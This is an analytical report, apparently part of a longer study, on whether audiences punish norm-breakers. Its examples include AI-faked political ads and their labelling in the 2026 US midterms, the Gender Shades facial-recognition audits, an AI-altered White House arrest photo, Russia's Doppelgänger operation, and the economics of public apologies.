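Most evidence on how audiences treat norm-breakers comes from studies involving stolen coffee, parking spaces and invented college elections. A few researchers have tested how voters respond when they learn that a party's candidates fake videos of their opponents. Voters dislike the practice but rate the party much as they did before. Experiments that put AI labels on campaign advertisements suggest that using AI can hurt individual candidates, at least fictional ones. Meanwhile, American campaigns spent far more on AI advertising in 2026 than ever before.

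### Disapproval without a penalty

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) ran the most thorough test, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*. They questioned more than 7,600 Americans in three studies between April and June 2024, and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan for each study before collecting data.

An April survey of 1,199 people covered fifteen ways campaigns use AI. Respondents read short descriptions of some of these uses and marked on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each "is not how political campaigns should act". Five of the uses were deceptive, including deepfakes that smear an opponent, robocalls in which AI poses as the candidate, and social media posts from invented supporters. Between 64% and 70% of respondents rated each of these five as a breach of the norm.

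Much of the disapproval seems to be of AI in politics in general, since 53% also objected to campaigns using AI to transcribe meetings and 48% to using it to plan routes for door-to-door volunteers. Smearing an opponent with a deepfake drew only about 15 percentage points more objections than transcription did.

In the second study, 1,985 people read a text about faked videos, AI in voter outreach or AI in office work, or read nothing. Reading about faked videos made people more worried and more inclined to see a breach of norms than reading nothing did, but it did not change how they rated either party. The text said that candidates from all parties made such videos, so readers had nobody in particular to blame.

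So the third study named a culprit. Jungherr and colleagues recruited 4,451 people, split almost evenly between Democrats, Republicans and independents. A third of each group read that Democratic candidates use AI to make videos of their opponents in invented scenes, a third read the same about Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. The text stated plainly that the videos were "pure fiction". Everyone then rated both parties from 1 to 7. These are the changes compared with the people who read nothing:

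| Respondents | Party that faked the videos | Belief that AI use breaks campaign norms | Rating of the party that faked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Democratic | +0.56 | −0.12 |
| Democrats | Republican | +0.84 | −0.08 |
| Independents | Democratic | +0.50 | −0.09 |
| Independents | Republican | +0.62 | +0.11 |
| Republicans | Democratic | +0.54 | −0.02 |
| Republicans | Republican | +0.23 | +0.14 |

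Every group saw a greater breach after reading the text, although the increase was barely statistically significant among Republicans who read about their own party. None of the six changes in the parties' ratings was significant, and they averaged almost exactly zero. Inattention can't explain this, because at least 85% of readers in every group later remembered that the text was about faked videos, and at least 91% remembered which party it named.

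The question about norms asked whether campaigns should use AI, not about the named party's videos. A Republican could therefore decide that AI has no place in campaigning and think no worse of the Republicans who use it. Jungherr and colleagues expected this loyalty from supporters. They also expected harsher judgment from opponents, which they did not find. Democrats who had read nothing already rated the Republican Party 1.99 out of 7, so their opinion had little room to fall. The result for independents is more telling, because they had rated the parties 2.71 and 3.39, which left room for a penalty, and they imposed none.

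### What the equivalence tests add

A finding of "no significant change" doesn't prove that there is no penalty. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no effect and checks whether the data would be unlikely if that were true. A small or noisy study often can't rule out that assumption even when the effect is real.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true effect is at least as large as the smallest one the researchers would care about. They check whether the data make this hard to believe, once for a loss and once for a gain. If the data contradict both assumptions, the true effect probably lies between those two sizes, close to zero.

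Jungherr and colleagues set the threshold for their equivalence tests in advance at 0.216 of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.3 of a point on the seven-point scale. They made twelve comparisons, covering three groups of respondents, two texts and two parties. Eleven showed no significant change, and in those the tests ruled out an effect as large as the threshold. A loss of a tenth of a point is still possible, and among independents that could matter in a very close race. But a loss that small seems unlikely to deter a campaign that expects any sizeable gain from the video.

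In the twelfth comparison, oddly, Republicans who read that their own party had faked videos rated the Democrats 0.19 lower. Perhaps reading about their opponents in invented scandals reminded them why they disliked the other side. But one significant result among twelve would not be surprising even if there were no real effect, and no other group showed this pattern.

The net audience reaction to these parties is near zero, so they escape punishment but gain no reward. Republicans rated their own party 0.14 higher after reading about its fakes, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also did not recreate the conditions in which supporters seem to reward open norm-breaking. The text did not portray the system as unfair to them or quote outraged critics, and respondents never saw a video they could enjoy.

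The design could also have hidden a penalty. Respondents read one paragraph about a party's candidates in general, which is unlikely to change many people's opinion of the Democratic or Republican Party. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that a short text may understate the effect of vivid videos, repeated exposure and weeks of news coverage. They asked about parties rather than named candidates, and measured ratings rather than votes. They did not try to make the third study's sample representative, and voters in less polarised countries might react differently.

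### Blaming the technology

In the second study, 38% of respondents who had read about faked campaign videos agreed that the development and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately for the time being, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing. Their support for controls on AI in elections was also higher, by 0.61 on a seven-point scale. One of the proposals they rated was that platforms should ban parties that repeatedly publish AI-made material. So people who wouldn't rate a party lower themselves were more willing to let someone else punish it.

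According to Jungherr and colleagues, a campaign that fakes a video gets whatever advantage the video brings, while the resulting distrust falls on AI developers and on rival campaigns that use the technology honestly. They worry that this distrust will lead to sweeping bans that stifle useful applications. They may be reading a lot into answers people gave just after a paragraph about fakes. In the third study, support for a halt rose only among Democrats, by 12 points when the fakes were Republican and by 7 when they were Democratic. Either way, the prospect of stricter AI laws gives a campaign very little reason to hold back, since its opponents would face the same laws.

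### Candidates whose advertisements carry an AI label

Labels produced a different result. In 2024 Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, and three co-authors showed about a thousand people advertisements for fictional candidates, some with a disclaimer about AI. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, viewers who saw the disclaimer found the candidate less trustworthy and less appealing. After attack advertisements, they were more likely to think badly of the sponsor than of the target. The researchers called this a "backfire effect". According to a summary on Slashdot, labels hurt candidates whether they had used AI harmlessly or to deceive.

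A disagreement with Jungherr and colleagues was perhaps to be expected, because a fictional candidate has no record or goodwill, so a single label can make up a large part of what a viewer knows. By the same reasoning, a little-known candidate in a primary or council race may risk more by using AI than a party's Senate nominee, though none of these studies compared the two.

The label alone may also do the damage. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade body whose members make campaign advertisements, produced two versions of an advertisement for an invented mayoral candidate, one using AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions and one using no AI. It showed both with and without a disclaimer and recorded viewers' reactions from moment to moment. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports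 that approval dropped sharply when the disclaimer appeared, and that mistrust rose even when the advertisement contained no AI. Large type did more harm than small type, which many viewers did not notice. The association has an interest in looser labelling rules, but its result fits what Brennen's team found.

If viewers penalise the label rather than the deception, the penalty falls on campaigns that disclose. A campaign that hides its use of AI avoids the penalty until someone finds out, and the party ratings in the third study suggest that exposure may then do its party very little harm. A label in tiny print avoids the penalty nearly as well as no label and may also satisfy the law, so a campaign can bend the rules with little harm to itself.

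Labels also don't seem to undo much of the persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), more than 1,500 people read policy messages with an AI label, a human label or no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but it made little difference to how much the messages persuaded them. Older readers, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, which might matter to a campaign with older voters. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 people a news article about a proposed public policy. They found that the AI label made the article seem less accurate, but judged its other effects limited.

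These were written arguments, and their merits don't depend on who wrote them. A realistic fake should lose more of its force once viewers know it is fake. But Travis Ridout, a political scientist who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, told Fortune that viewers who recognise an advertisement as AI may still absorb its misinformation.

### The 2026 midterms

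Until recently, campaigns seem to have expected a worse reaction than these experiments found. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared how the press and the public would respond. This is reputational deterrence, and it depended on the reaction campaigns expected. The Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements during the 2024 elections.

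The caution did not last. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put known spending on advertisements made or enhanced with AI at $19.7 million by late May, about 1% of all advertising in races for Congress and governor. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), published on 4 September, counted 164 such advertisements and just under $80 million in spending. By 11 October, the totals were 220 advertisements and more than $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put total spending at $187 million.

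The project's staff find these advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for telltale visuals. They warn that the count is too low, because discreet uses of AI may escape notice. The method probably also over-represents advertisements that caused a fuss, since those reach the news. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, notes that AI may have supplied anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness, so the total doesn't measure deception.

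In the September count, 69% of the AI advertisements carried no disclaimer. These accounted for 78% of the spending, so the bigger purchases were less likely to have one. By October the unlabelled share had risen to 73%, although about thirty states by then required some kind of disclaimer. Campaigns could have believed that they would lose votes by labelling the advertisements but not by leaving the labels off. They could also have used AI to save money and not thought about labels.

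Republican candidates and groups paid for 81% of the October advertisements and accounted for 88% of the spending, while Democrats paid for 12% of the advertisements. Ridout attributes the gap to Republican voters, whose leaders have championed AI, being more likely to react neutrally or favourably. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images has been "a really normalizing force". Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm only while they believe that others do. If she is right, a president who posts such images gives campaigns a reason to think the norm has lapsed.

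Political consultants also differ by party, though the gap is smaller than in spending. In a survey reported by the polling site FiftyPlusOne (2026), 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic ones thought it ethical to make a whole advertisement with AI and not disclose it. Most consultants in both parties did not share that view.

Voters still objected to the fakes themselves. Greenwood also reports an October poll by the consultants' foundation in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. With that much agreement, the reputational penalty should have been about as strong as it can get, but spending still rose. Better and cheaper tools must explain some of the increase, because they raised the gain from AI advertising regardless of what voters thought. We can't tell from the spending figures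 how much of the increase came from the tools and how much, if any, came from a lower expected penalty.

### Some of the fakes

The Senate race in Texas produced the most discussed examples. Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with Donald Trump, announced in June that it would spend six figures on an advertisement about the Democrat James Talarico. In it, an AI likeness of Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" that praises gender transitions for minors. The campaign of his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, later ran an advertisement in which an AI Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico replied that he had tried to ban such deepfakes by law "because they are misleading", and said of those behind the advertisement, "They are lying about a candidate in this race."

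A defender of these advertisements could fairly say that nobody would mistake a singing parody or the crayon for real footage. The monologue is harder to excuse as a joke, because it puts words in Talarico's mouth on subjects that voters know he talks about. A viewer could easily recognise the picture as fake and still believe the speech, which is the case that worries Ridout. He adds that a candidate who has to keep rebutting inventions has less time to explain a programme, so the inventions harm the target even if they don't harm the sponsor.

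Democrats also used AI fakery, and not only in attacks. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman from Texas, used AI to make a crowd look larger in an advertisement. She also posted a synthetic video of herself, Trump and others as babies. The enlarged crowd was a small deception, and the video was too obviously fake to mislead anyone.

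Republican candidates for governor in Georgia used AI to attack each other in the primary. Brad Raffensperger showed his opponents firing guns in the air and fighting with padded poles. Burt Jones released an advertisement made entirely with AI in which his rival Rick Jackson shovels money into a furnace. Party loyalty can't protect a candidate from backlash in a primary, because his target has the support of voters from the same party. Both men went ahead anyway, which suggests they expected Republican voters to tolerate cartoonish attacks.

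Some candidates may use AI for purposes other than winning votes. Spencer Pratt became widely known partly through comic-book AI videos of himself and his rivals while running for office in California. Fans made many of them, and he shared them on his own pages. FiftyPlusOne speculates that such videos excite online influencers who already like the candidate, which brings followers and donations without necessarily winning over local voters. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite related evidence from a presidential election, in which AI images posted by the most prolific sharers drew more positive and less toxic replies. Those replies probably came mostly from followers, so they would reflect the approval of a friendly audience and are weak evidence about the wider electorate.

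Andrew Cuomo, the former Democratic governor of New York, drew widespread criticism for AI advertisements about Zohran Mamdani when he ran for mayor of New York City as an independent in 2025. Mamdani won, but the result is not enough to tell whether the advertisements hurt or helped Cuomo, because the two men also differed in party, record and policies, and voters saw much else during the campaign.

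Campaigns choose where to use AI, and they spend most on television where the contest is close or the candidate is in trouble. Comparing AI users with other campaigns in the November 2026 midterms would therefore mix the effect of the advertisements with the reasons for buying them. In September, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it was unclear whether the advertisements would bring out voters. Finding out would take an experiment in which a campaign or research group randomly chose which districts saw an advertisement and then compared the votes.

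## Naming and shaming actors who want the attention

Public exposure can change what AI companies do. In 2018 researchers named three sellers of face-analysis software whose products worked badly for darker-skinned women, and all three released better versions within seven months. Those companies risked losing customers and could fix the fault. But some politicians and propagandists want publicity, and exposing them provides it.

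### Three companies that fixed what critics named

The Gender Shades audit, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested services that guess whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman. The services came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Just under half of the people in the photographs had darker skin, a much larger share than in the usual test sets. Each service made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

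Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the error rate for the group a service handled worst minus the rate for the group it handled best, in percentage points:

| | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
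|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 |

The exposure met all the conditions for a reputational sanction. The audit revealed a fault that a single customer would probably never have noticed and tied it to named products. Hardly anyone would defend software that fails darker-skinned women, so the companies had no supporters to applaud them for it. The developers who paid for these services could switch to a rival. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once helped, because when one reacts the others feel pressure to follow. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

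The companies also had almost nothing to gain from leaving the fault alone, because better results for darker-skinned women improved the overall accuracy they were selling.

The software might have improved without the audit. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so Raji and Buolamwini could not compare how fast the named and unnamed companies improved. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so the timing was probably not a coincidence.

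The effect was narrow, though. *Saving Face* (2020) tested face-analysis services on a different set of photographs. In telling men from women, the gap was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, which the second audit had named by then, but 19.1 points for Clarifai, which neither audit had named. *Saving Face* warns that companies may fix only the tasks on which outsiders have publicly tested them. A United States government study of 189 algorithms found a similar limit on another task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The software wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm.

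A harder test of naming and shaming began on 18 November 2026, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among those building it.

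Anthropic sells partly on its reputation for caution, so its staff, customers and investors might care about the statement. But the signatories object to the company's central strategy, which would be far harder to change than a faulty classifier. The harm they fear would also affect everyone, not just Anthropic's customers, and when British regulators punished firms for harming outsiders, the firms' share prices did not measurably fall. It is too early to tell whether the statement has hurt Anthropic.

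### The provocation cycle

In *Far-Right Populist Strategies of Mobilization*, the Austrian linguist Ruth Wodak describes a repeating pattern of scandal that she calls a "perpetuum mobile", or perpetual-motion machine. One of her examples is a February 2018 Facebook post in which Heinz-Christian Strache, then vice-chancellor of Austria and leader of the Freedom Party (FPÖ), called the public broadcaster ORF a place where lies become news and singled out one of its presenters, Armin Wolf.

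The cycle starts when a politician says or posts something he expects to cause a scandal, which lets him choose what everyone talks about. In *Let's Confront the "Dead Cat"* (2025), an interview with the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, Wodak compares the method to dropping a dead cat on the table when the conversation becomes uncomfortable. She recalls that when trade unions began organising strikes against longer legal working hours, the government of the conservative People's Party and the FPÖ started talking about banning headscarves in kindergartens and primary schools, where almost no girls wore them. The government said the ban would protect young girls. It may have wanted the ban for its own sake and also welcomed the distraction.

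The media then report the scandal in detail, which gives the politician publicity he would otherwise have to pay for. Critics probably help him most at this stage. Newspapers reprint the post to show how bad it is, and opponents share it with people who would otherwise never have seen it. But if nobody challenges a falsehood, people may believe it.

Next, the politician denies the reports or redefines what he did, as when Strache tried to present his post as satire. The redefinition gives undecided people a reason not to condemn him. It also shifts the argument from what he posted to what he meant, which nobody can check. Critics who speculate about his motives help him do this.

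The politician then claims to be the victim, which Wodak calls victim-perpetrator reversal. Wodak (2019), in *‘The boundaries of what can be said have shifted’*, gives the example of far-right politicians who say they are fighting a "language police" and answer any criticism by complaining of a campaign against them. If supporters believe he is being persecuted, they may feel the same sense of unfairness that helped the lying candidate in the invented college election. Critics make this easier when they exaggerate the offence or condemn his voters along with him.

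After that he alleges a conspiracy and names scapegoats. If newspapers, universities and rival parties all condemn him in similar words, he can cite their agreement as evidence that they are working together. Naming and shaming ordinarily gains force when many people join in, but for an audience that already distrusts these institutions, ten condemnations may carry no more weight than one, and could carry less.

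Finally, the politician apologises ambiguously or not at all, and new accusations or another provocation replace the old story before anyone has settled it. Wodak thinks the repetition gradually accustoms people to statements that used to be taboo. If so, each round lowers the penalty for the next, even when it wins him no supporters.

Wodak built this account from case studies of what politicians and journalists did, and she did not measure how voters responded. The benefits at each stage are therefore plausible but unproven, and scandals usually hurt politicians. Her cases also come from the far right, and the same steps might not work as well for politicians on the left or in the centre, who have different audiences.

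Wolf interrupted Strache's own cycle by taking legal action the next day. By 13 March, Strache had published an apology and paid €10,000, which Wolf gave to an archive on the Austrian resistance. The proceedings cut short the argument about satire, but they did not obviously weaken the party's position against the broadcaster. In May an FPÖ politician became chair of ORF's board of trustees, and in June the government promised a new media law.

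Wodak advises critics to use irony, fact-checking, law enforcement and commentary that explains the manoeuvre instead of repeating its content. She also wants opponents to refuse to discuss the provocateur's subject and raise their own. Some of this advice conflicts, because a fact-check has to discuss the provocateur's claim. She concedes in the oiip interview that facts very often don't help, and puts more faith in small local conversations where people can explain why they are angry.

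### The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

A picture that the White House posted in January 2026 shows how the cycle works with AI. Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, helped lead a protest during a Sunday service at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where an immigration enforcement officer apparently serves as a pastor. Federal authorities arrested her the following Thursday. Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong's expression is neutral.

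About half an hour later, the White House posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong was sobbing. In the text, it called her a "far-left agitator". Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

Exposing the alteration took little skill because the original photo was already public. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* used image searches to trace the altered version to the White House account, where it had apparently first appeared. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who had been present, said she was "calm, rational, and dignified".

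The technical evidence was much less clear. SynthID, Google's system for detecting hidden marks that its AI tools leave in images, first indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture. A later test found the picture authentic, and Google could not explain the discrepancy. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, told CBS News that someone had probably edited the picture with AI. If Noem had not posted the original, critics would have had to rely on a detector that had given conflicting results and on the word of the defendant's lawyer.

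When CBS News asked whether the photograph had been altered, the press office sent a link to a post by Kaelan Dorr, a White House spokesman, that read, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." He also attacked people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes". Levy Armstrong faced charges over the protest but had not been convicted, and Kushner called the prosecution politically motivated.

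Much of this matches Wodak's cycle. The post caused an outcry, the press reported it widely, and officials redefined it as a meme without denying that it had been altered. Dorr turned the accusation back on the critics, though he did not portray the White House as a victim, and none of the reported replies alleged a conspiracy. He skipped the apology and promised further provocations.

### Whether it was a joke

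Such posts have a reasonable defence. Politicians have long mocked their opponents, and the Trump administration had been posting cartoonish AI images for months. A government that wanted to deceive the public would probably not have let a cabinet secretary publish the real photograph first. *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, who said that people who spend a lot of time online would "instantly recognize it as a meme".

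But Henry added that grandparents might not understand it and, because it looks real, would ask their children or grandchildren about it. So in defending the picture, he admits that some viewers will take it for a photograph. The original doesn't protect those viewers either, unless they have seen it.

David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani that calling the picture a meme seemed to be an attempt to pass it off as a joke, like the earlier cartoons, and presumably to shield the White House from criticism. He found its purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoons. A caricature is normally recognizable as one, but this picture changed only the woman's expression in a news photograph, the detail that showed viewers how she had behaved.

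Farid objected that, over time, people will find it harder to trust anything the White House publishes. Michael Spikes, who teaches news literacy at Northwestern University, said the government has a responsibility to give accurate information. These objections would apply even if most viewers got the joke, because an official account that mixes jokes with records of arrests leaves readers to work out which is which.

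The target also matters, because Levy Armstrong was awaiting trial and was less able to answer back than an election opponent. Kushner argued that the fictitious picture would prejudice potential jurors. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer with no stated part in the case, thought the prosecution itself was the real outrage and did not expect the picture to bring "any meaningful sanction from a judge".

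AI fakes about immigration enforcement did not come only from the government's side. Huamani describes fake videos of people confronting immigration officers, or throwing food in their faces, that drew views from opponents of the agency. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, thought that most of the accounts posting them wanted clicks and that some viewers watched them as "fan fiction". Those accounts have little reputation at stake, unlike the White House.

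### A reward or only a missing penalty

Officials behaved as though exposure would not hurt them. Dorr promised more memes, and Abigail Jackson, the deputy press secretary, mocked the critics. Henry thought a fierce reaction was useful because it helps a post go viral. If he is right, critics helped spread a picture they wanted people to disbelieve.

That doesn't show that the administration benefited. Going viral is useful only if it brings something else, such as donations, volunteers or support for the arrests. No reported figures show that the picture improved supporters' opinion of the administration or worsened undecided people's. Its effect would be hard to measure by polling, because the arrests came during a furious national argument over an immigration officer's killing of Renee Good, which must have affected opinion far more than one image.

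Defiance can also be useful even if supporters don't enjoy the breach. An official who visibly ignores criticism may persuade critics that it is pointless, so that they complain less next time, which would lower the penalty for later breaches. Officials may also simply have misjudged the public.

The experiment on faked campaign videos suggests that the safer reading is that there is no penalty, since voters disapproved but did not rate the party responsible any lower. Donald Trump also cannot run for president again, so undecided voters matter less to him personally, though not to his party. The effect on other people's behaviour may matter more than any gain to the White House. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Huamani that such posts give other powerful people permission to share unlabelled synthetic images.

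### When the audience that matters is the client

Stronger evidence that exposure can be a reward comes from inside a Russian propaganda contractor, the Social Design Agency (SDA). The SDA helped run Doppelgänger, an operation that from 2022 cloned the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and the *Washington Post*. A clone usually contained one false or slanted story, and its other links led to the real newspaper. The agency's staff then posted comments on social media to draw readers to the clone.

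In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the agency's files to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Estonian outlet Delfi. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied them and discussed his findings in a podcast, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. In some internal reports, the agency boasted about its exposure before giving any figures for what it had done. The first sentence of a promotional video for the Russian presidential administration mentioned the exposure and the name Doppelgänger that came with it.

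Rid explains this by arguing that the agency's most important audience was the Kremlin, the client who paid for the work, and not the German or American public. In the net audience reaction, the client had nearly all the audience weight and Western readers had almost none. Western officials who called the operation a grave threat were, in effect, recommending the agency to its client.

Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, reached a similar conclusion from the same leak. They found that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had used Western countermeasures to strengthen its own position.

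The files are better evidence of what the agency told its client than of what the client believed. A contractor with weak results will advertise whatever it has, and Rid found the agency's internal claims too careless to accept as proof of its achievements. Officials in Moscow may also have discounted the press cuttings. But the agency kept the work, and it presumably would not have led with its exposure if it expected that to embarrass the client.

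A newer leak suggests the habit has continued. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, describe several dozen files that point to the agency and to officials of the presidential administration. One file reports on a September 2025 operation that left severed pig heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. It ends with a long list of news articles and the sentence "The operation received wide coverage in world media outlets." Other files acknowledge that fact-checkers debunked false stories about the Ukrainian president and the Armenian prime minister, but still claim tens of millions of views for one and more than ten million for the other. Neither the agency nor the presidential administration answered the reporters' requests for comment.

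The pig heads were meant to set communities against each other, so reports of the attack were part of the plan whether or not anyone traced it to Russia. Only the Doppelgänger files show an actor using its own exposure to its advantage, as the agency boasted that people had identified it as the culprit. One leaked message does hint at a wider motive, the idea that Russia looks more like a global power the more influence campaigns it takes part in.

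AI made the agency look more formidable than it was. In its announcement about Doppelgänger, the US Justice Department stressed Russia's use of cutting-edge AI. Rid found one document about AI in the leaked files, a 2023 memo telling staff to run memes through ChatGPT in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. He accepts that the agency probably used AI elsewhere. The later files include a plan to produce hundreds of AI videos for French social media, so its use of AI may have grown.

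### What exposure can still do to a hostile government

Governments name foreign propagandists for two largely separate reasons. *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a report for a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, reviews responses to foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). Naming the culprit may deter by showing that investigators can detect the operation and by damaging the culprit's legitimacy. It also provides the evidence platforms need to remove accounts and governments need to impose sanctions or prosecute.

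Colley finds very little evidence for deterrence. Doppelgänger and the Chinese campaign Spamouflage both kept operating at scale after platforms had exposed them and removed many of their accounts. He adds that both arguably received more attention than their small effect deserved. Conclusive evidence either way would be hard to find, because outsiders usually cannot tell why a government abandons a campaign.

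Russia may lose little standing even among onlookers. Colley notes that people in countries on good terms with Russia or China may not believe Western accusations, and that their governments may respond with indifference or hostility. The Russian government can dismiss the accusations as coming from rivals, and Rochelle Terman found that criticism from rivals is the easiest to dismiss.

Rid still thinks that investigators should expose such operations. He argues that both too little and too much publicity help the adversary, so the amount should depend on the size of the threat. Some networks deserve a technical report for specialists, and only those that pose a serious risk belong on a front page. Journalists have to ask whether their article would reach more people than the operation did. He prefers exposure that comes with action, such as seizing web domains or removing accounts quickly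 enough that the operators cannot rebuild.

The 2024 leak also exposed the agency, and it seems to have hurt it more than the earlier headlines did. Rid guessed that the leak had embarrassed the agency in front of its funders by showing sloppy work and poor security instead of a powerful enemy. The newer files support his guess. After the leak, a participant whom a spreadsheet identifies as a senior official in the presidential administration demanded to know why staff had taken notes at closed meetings. By June 2025 another participant was reporting on how often the agency's head came to the office. The agency's operations still continued throughout 2025.

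## Public apologies

Critics who expose misconduct often then ask for an apology. An apology can strengthen deterrence considerably, because the person making it stops disputing what happened and publicly accepts that the norm applied, and others tempted to do the same see them back down. Verdict's *Sorry Studies* (2019), a commentary by legal scholars, adds that apologising affirms the standing of the injured person and signals an intention to do better.

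Apologizing is easy, and a politician could do it every week and post fakes in between. People have reason to believe an apology when the speaker loses something by making it. For a leader whose supporters admire defiance, much of that loss would be support from the people he most needs.

### Why an apology has to cost something

Economists have worked out the logic for companies. In the model that Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) set out in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, a customer has had a bad experience and can't tell whether the firm is unreliable or was merely unlucky. The firm can apologise at a cost κ. Write *b*₁ for her belief that the firm is trustworthy if it apologises, *b*₀ for her belief if it doesn't, *F*(*b*) for the chance that she stays when her belief is *b*, and π for the profit from keeping her. The firm apologises only if

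π × [*F*(*b*₁) − *F*(*b*₀)] > κ.

If apologising were free, good and bad firms would all do it, and customers would learn nothing from it. Apologising must therefore have a cost, and that cost must deter bad firms more than good ones. In the model it can, because customers eventually find out which firms are bad and leave them, so a bad firm gains less from winning a customer back.

Researchers tested apologies in 2017 on 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had arrived much later than the app estimated. Some riders got an apology by email, some a $5 coupon, some both and some neither. An apology alone had no reliable effect on later spending. In the first week, a coupon raised spending by about 1.5%, even after subtracting its value, with or without a basic apology. At four weeks the increase was still about 1.5% for the apology with a coupon, but 0.5% for the coupon alone, so the apology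 may have added something. Three of the four researchers had worked for Uber.

VoxEU's *Why do we apologise?*, a summary of the same research, describes two ways an apology can hurt the speaker besides costing money. An apology can carry a promise, which makes the next failure look worse. Riders who received apologies and then had more late trips reacted worse than if Uber had not apologised. An apology can also lower the speaker's status, since it admits a fault.

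Another prediction is that an apology helps least when the customer is fairly sure that the firm was to blame. The Uber apologies did work worst after moderately late rides, when riders were less able to blame traffic or weather than after a slight or an extreme delay. A party that fakes a picture of an opponent can't blame an outside cause, so its apology should help less.

Politicians rarely pay money as part of an apology unless a court is involved, so their apologies usually involve only a promise and a loss of status. Losing status affects a defiant leader differently from a company. According to Hahl and colleagues' theory of the lying demagogue, aggrieved voters trust a leader who has visibly given up the establishment's good opinion. An apology could weaken that trust because it looks like an attempt to win that good opinion back.

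Other people may not reward someone for apologizing publicly. Szanton et al. (2025) note that people who behave virtuously risk being accused of doing it for their reputation, and that public apologies, a familiar public relations strategy, are particularly open to this suspicion.

The example politician and company from the beginning of the report show the difference. Suppose an apology improves the reaction of undecided people from −2 to −1 and of opponents from −10 to −8, but lowers that of supporters from +4 to −1 because they feel let down. The company's net audience reaction improves from −3.8 to −3.1. The politician's falls from +1.2 to −1.35, although undecided people and opponents now think better of him. His apology would be unusually believable because it would damage his standing, and he is unlikely to make it for the same reason.

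### Experiments with public figures

*Donald Trump never apologizes for his controversial remarks. Here’s why he shouldn’t* (Good Authority, 2015) describes an experiment in which Richard Hanania, then a doctoral student in political science, asked 511 people to read about two real controversies. In one, the Republican senator Rand Paul had suggested that he disagreed with parts of the Civil Rights Act because he thought freedom included the right to discriminate on private property, though he also denounced racism. About half the participants read an ending in which Paul seemed apologetic, and the rest read that he stood firm. The controversy made 63% of the first group and 61% of the second less likely to vote for him, a difference that chance could easily explain.

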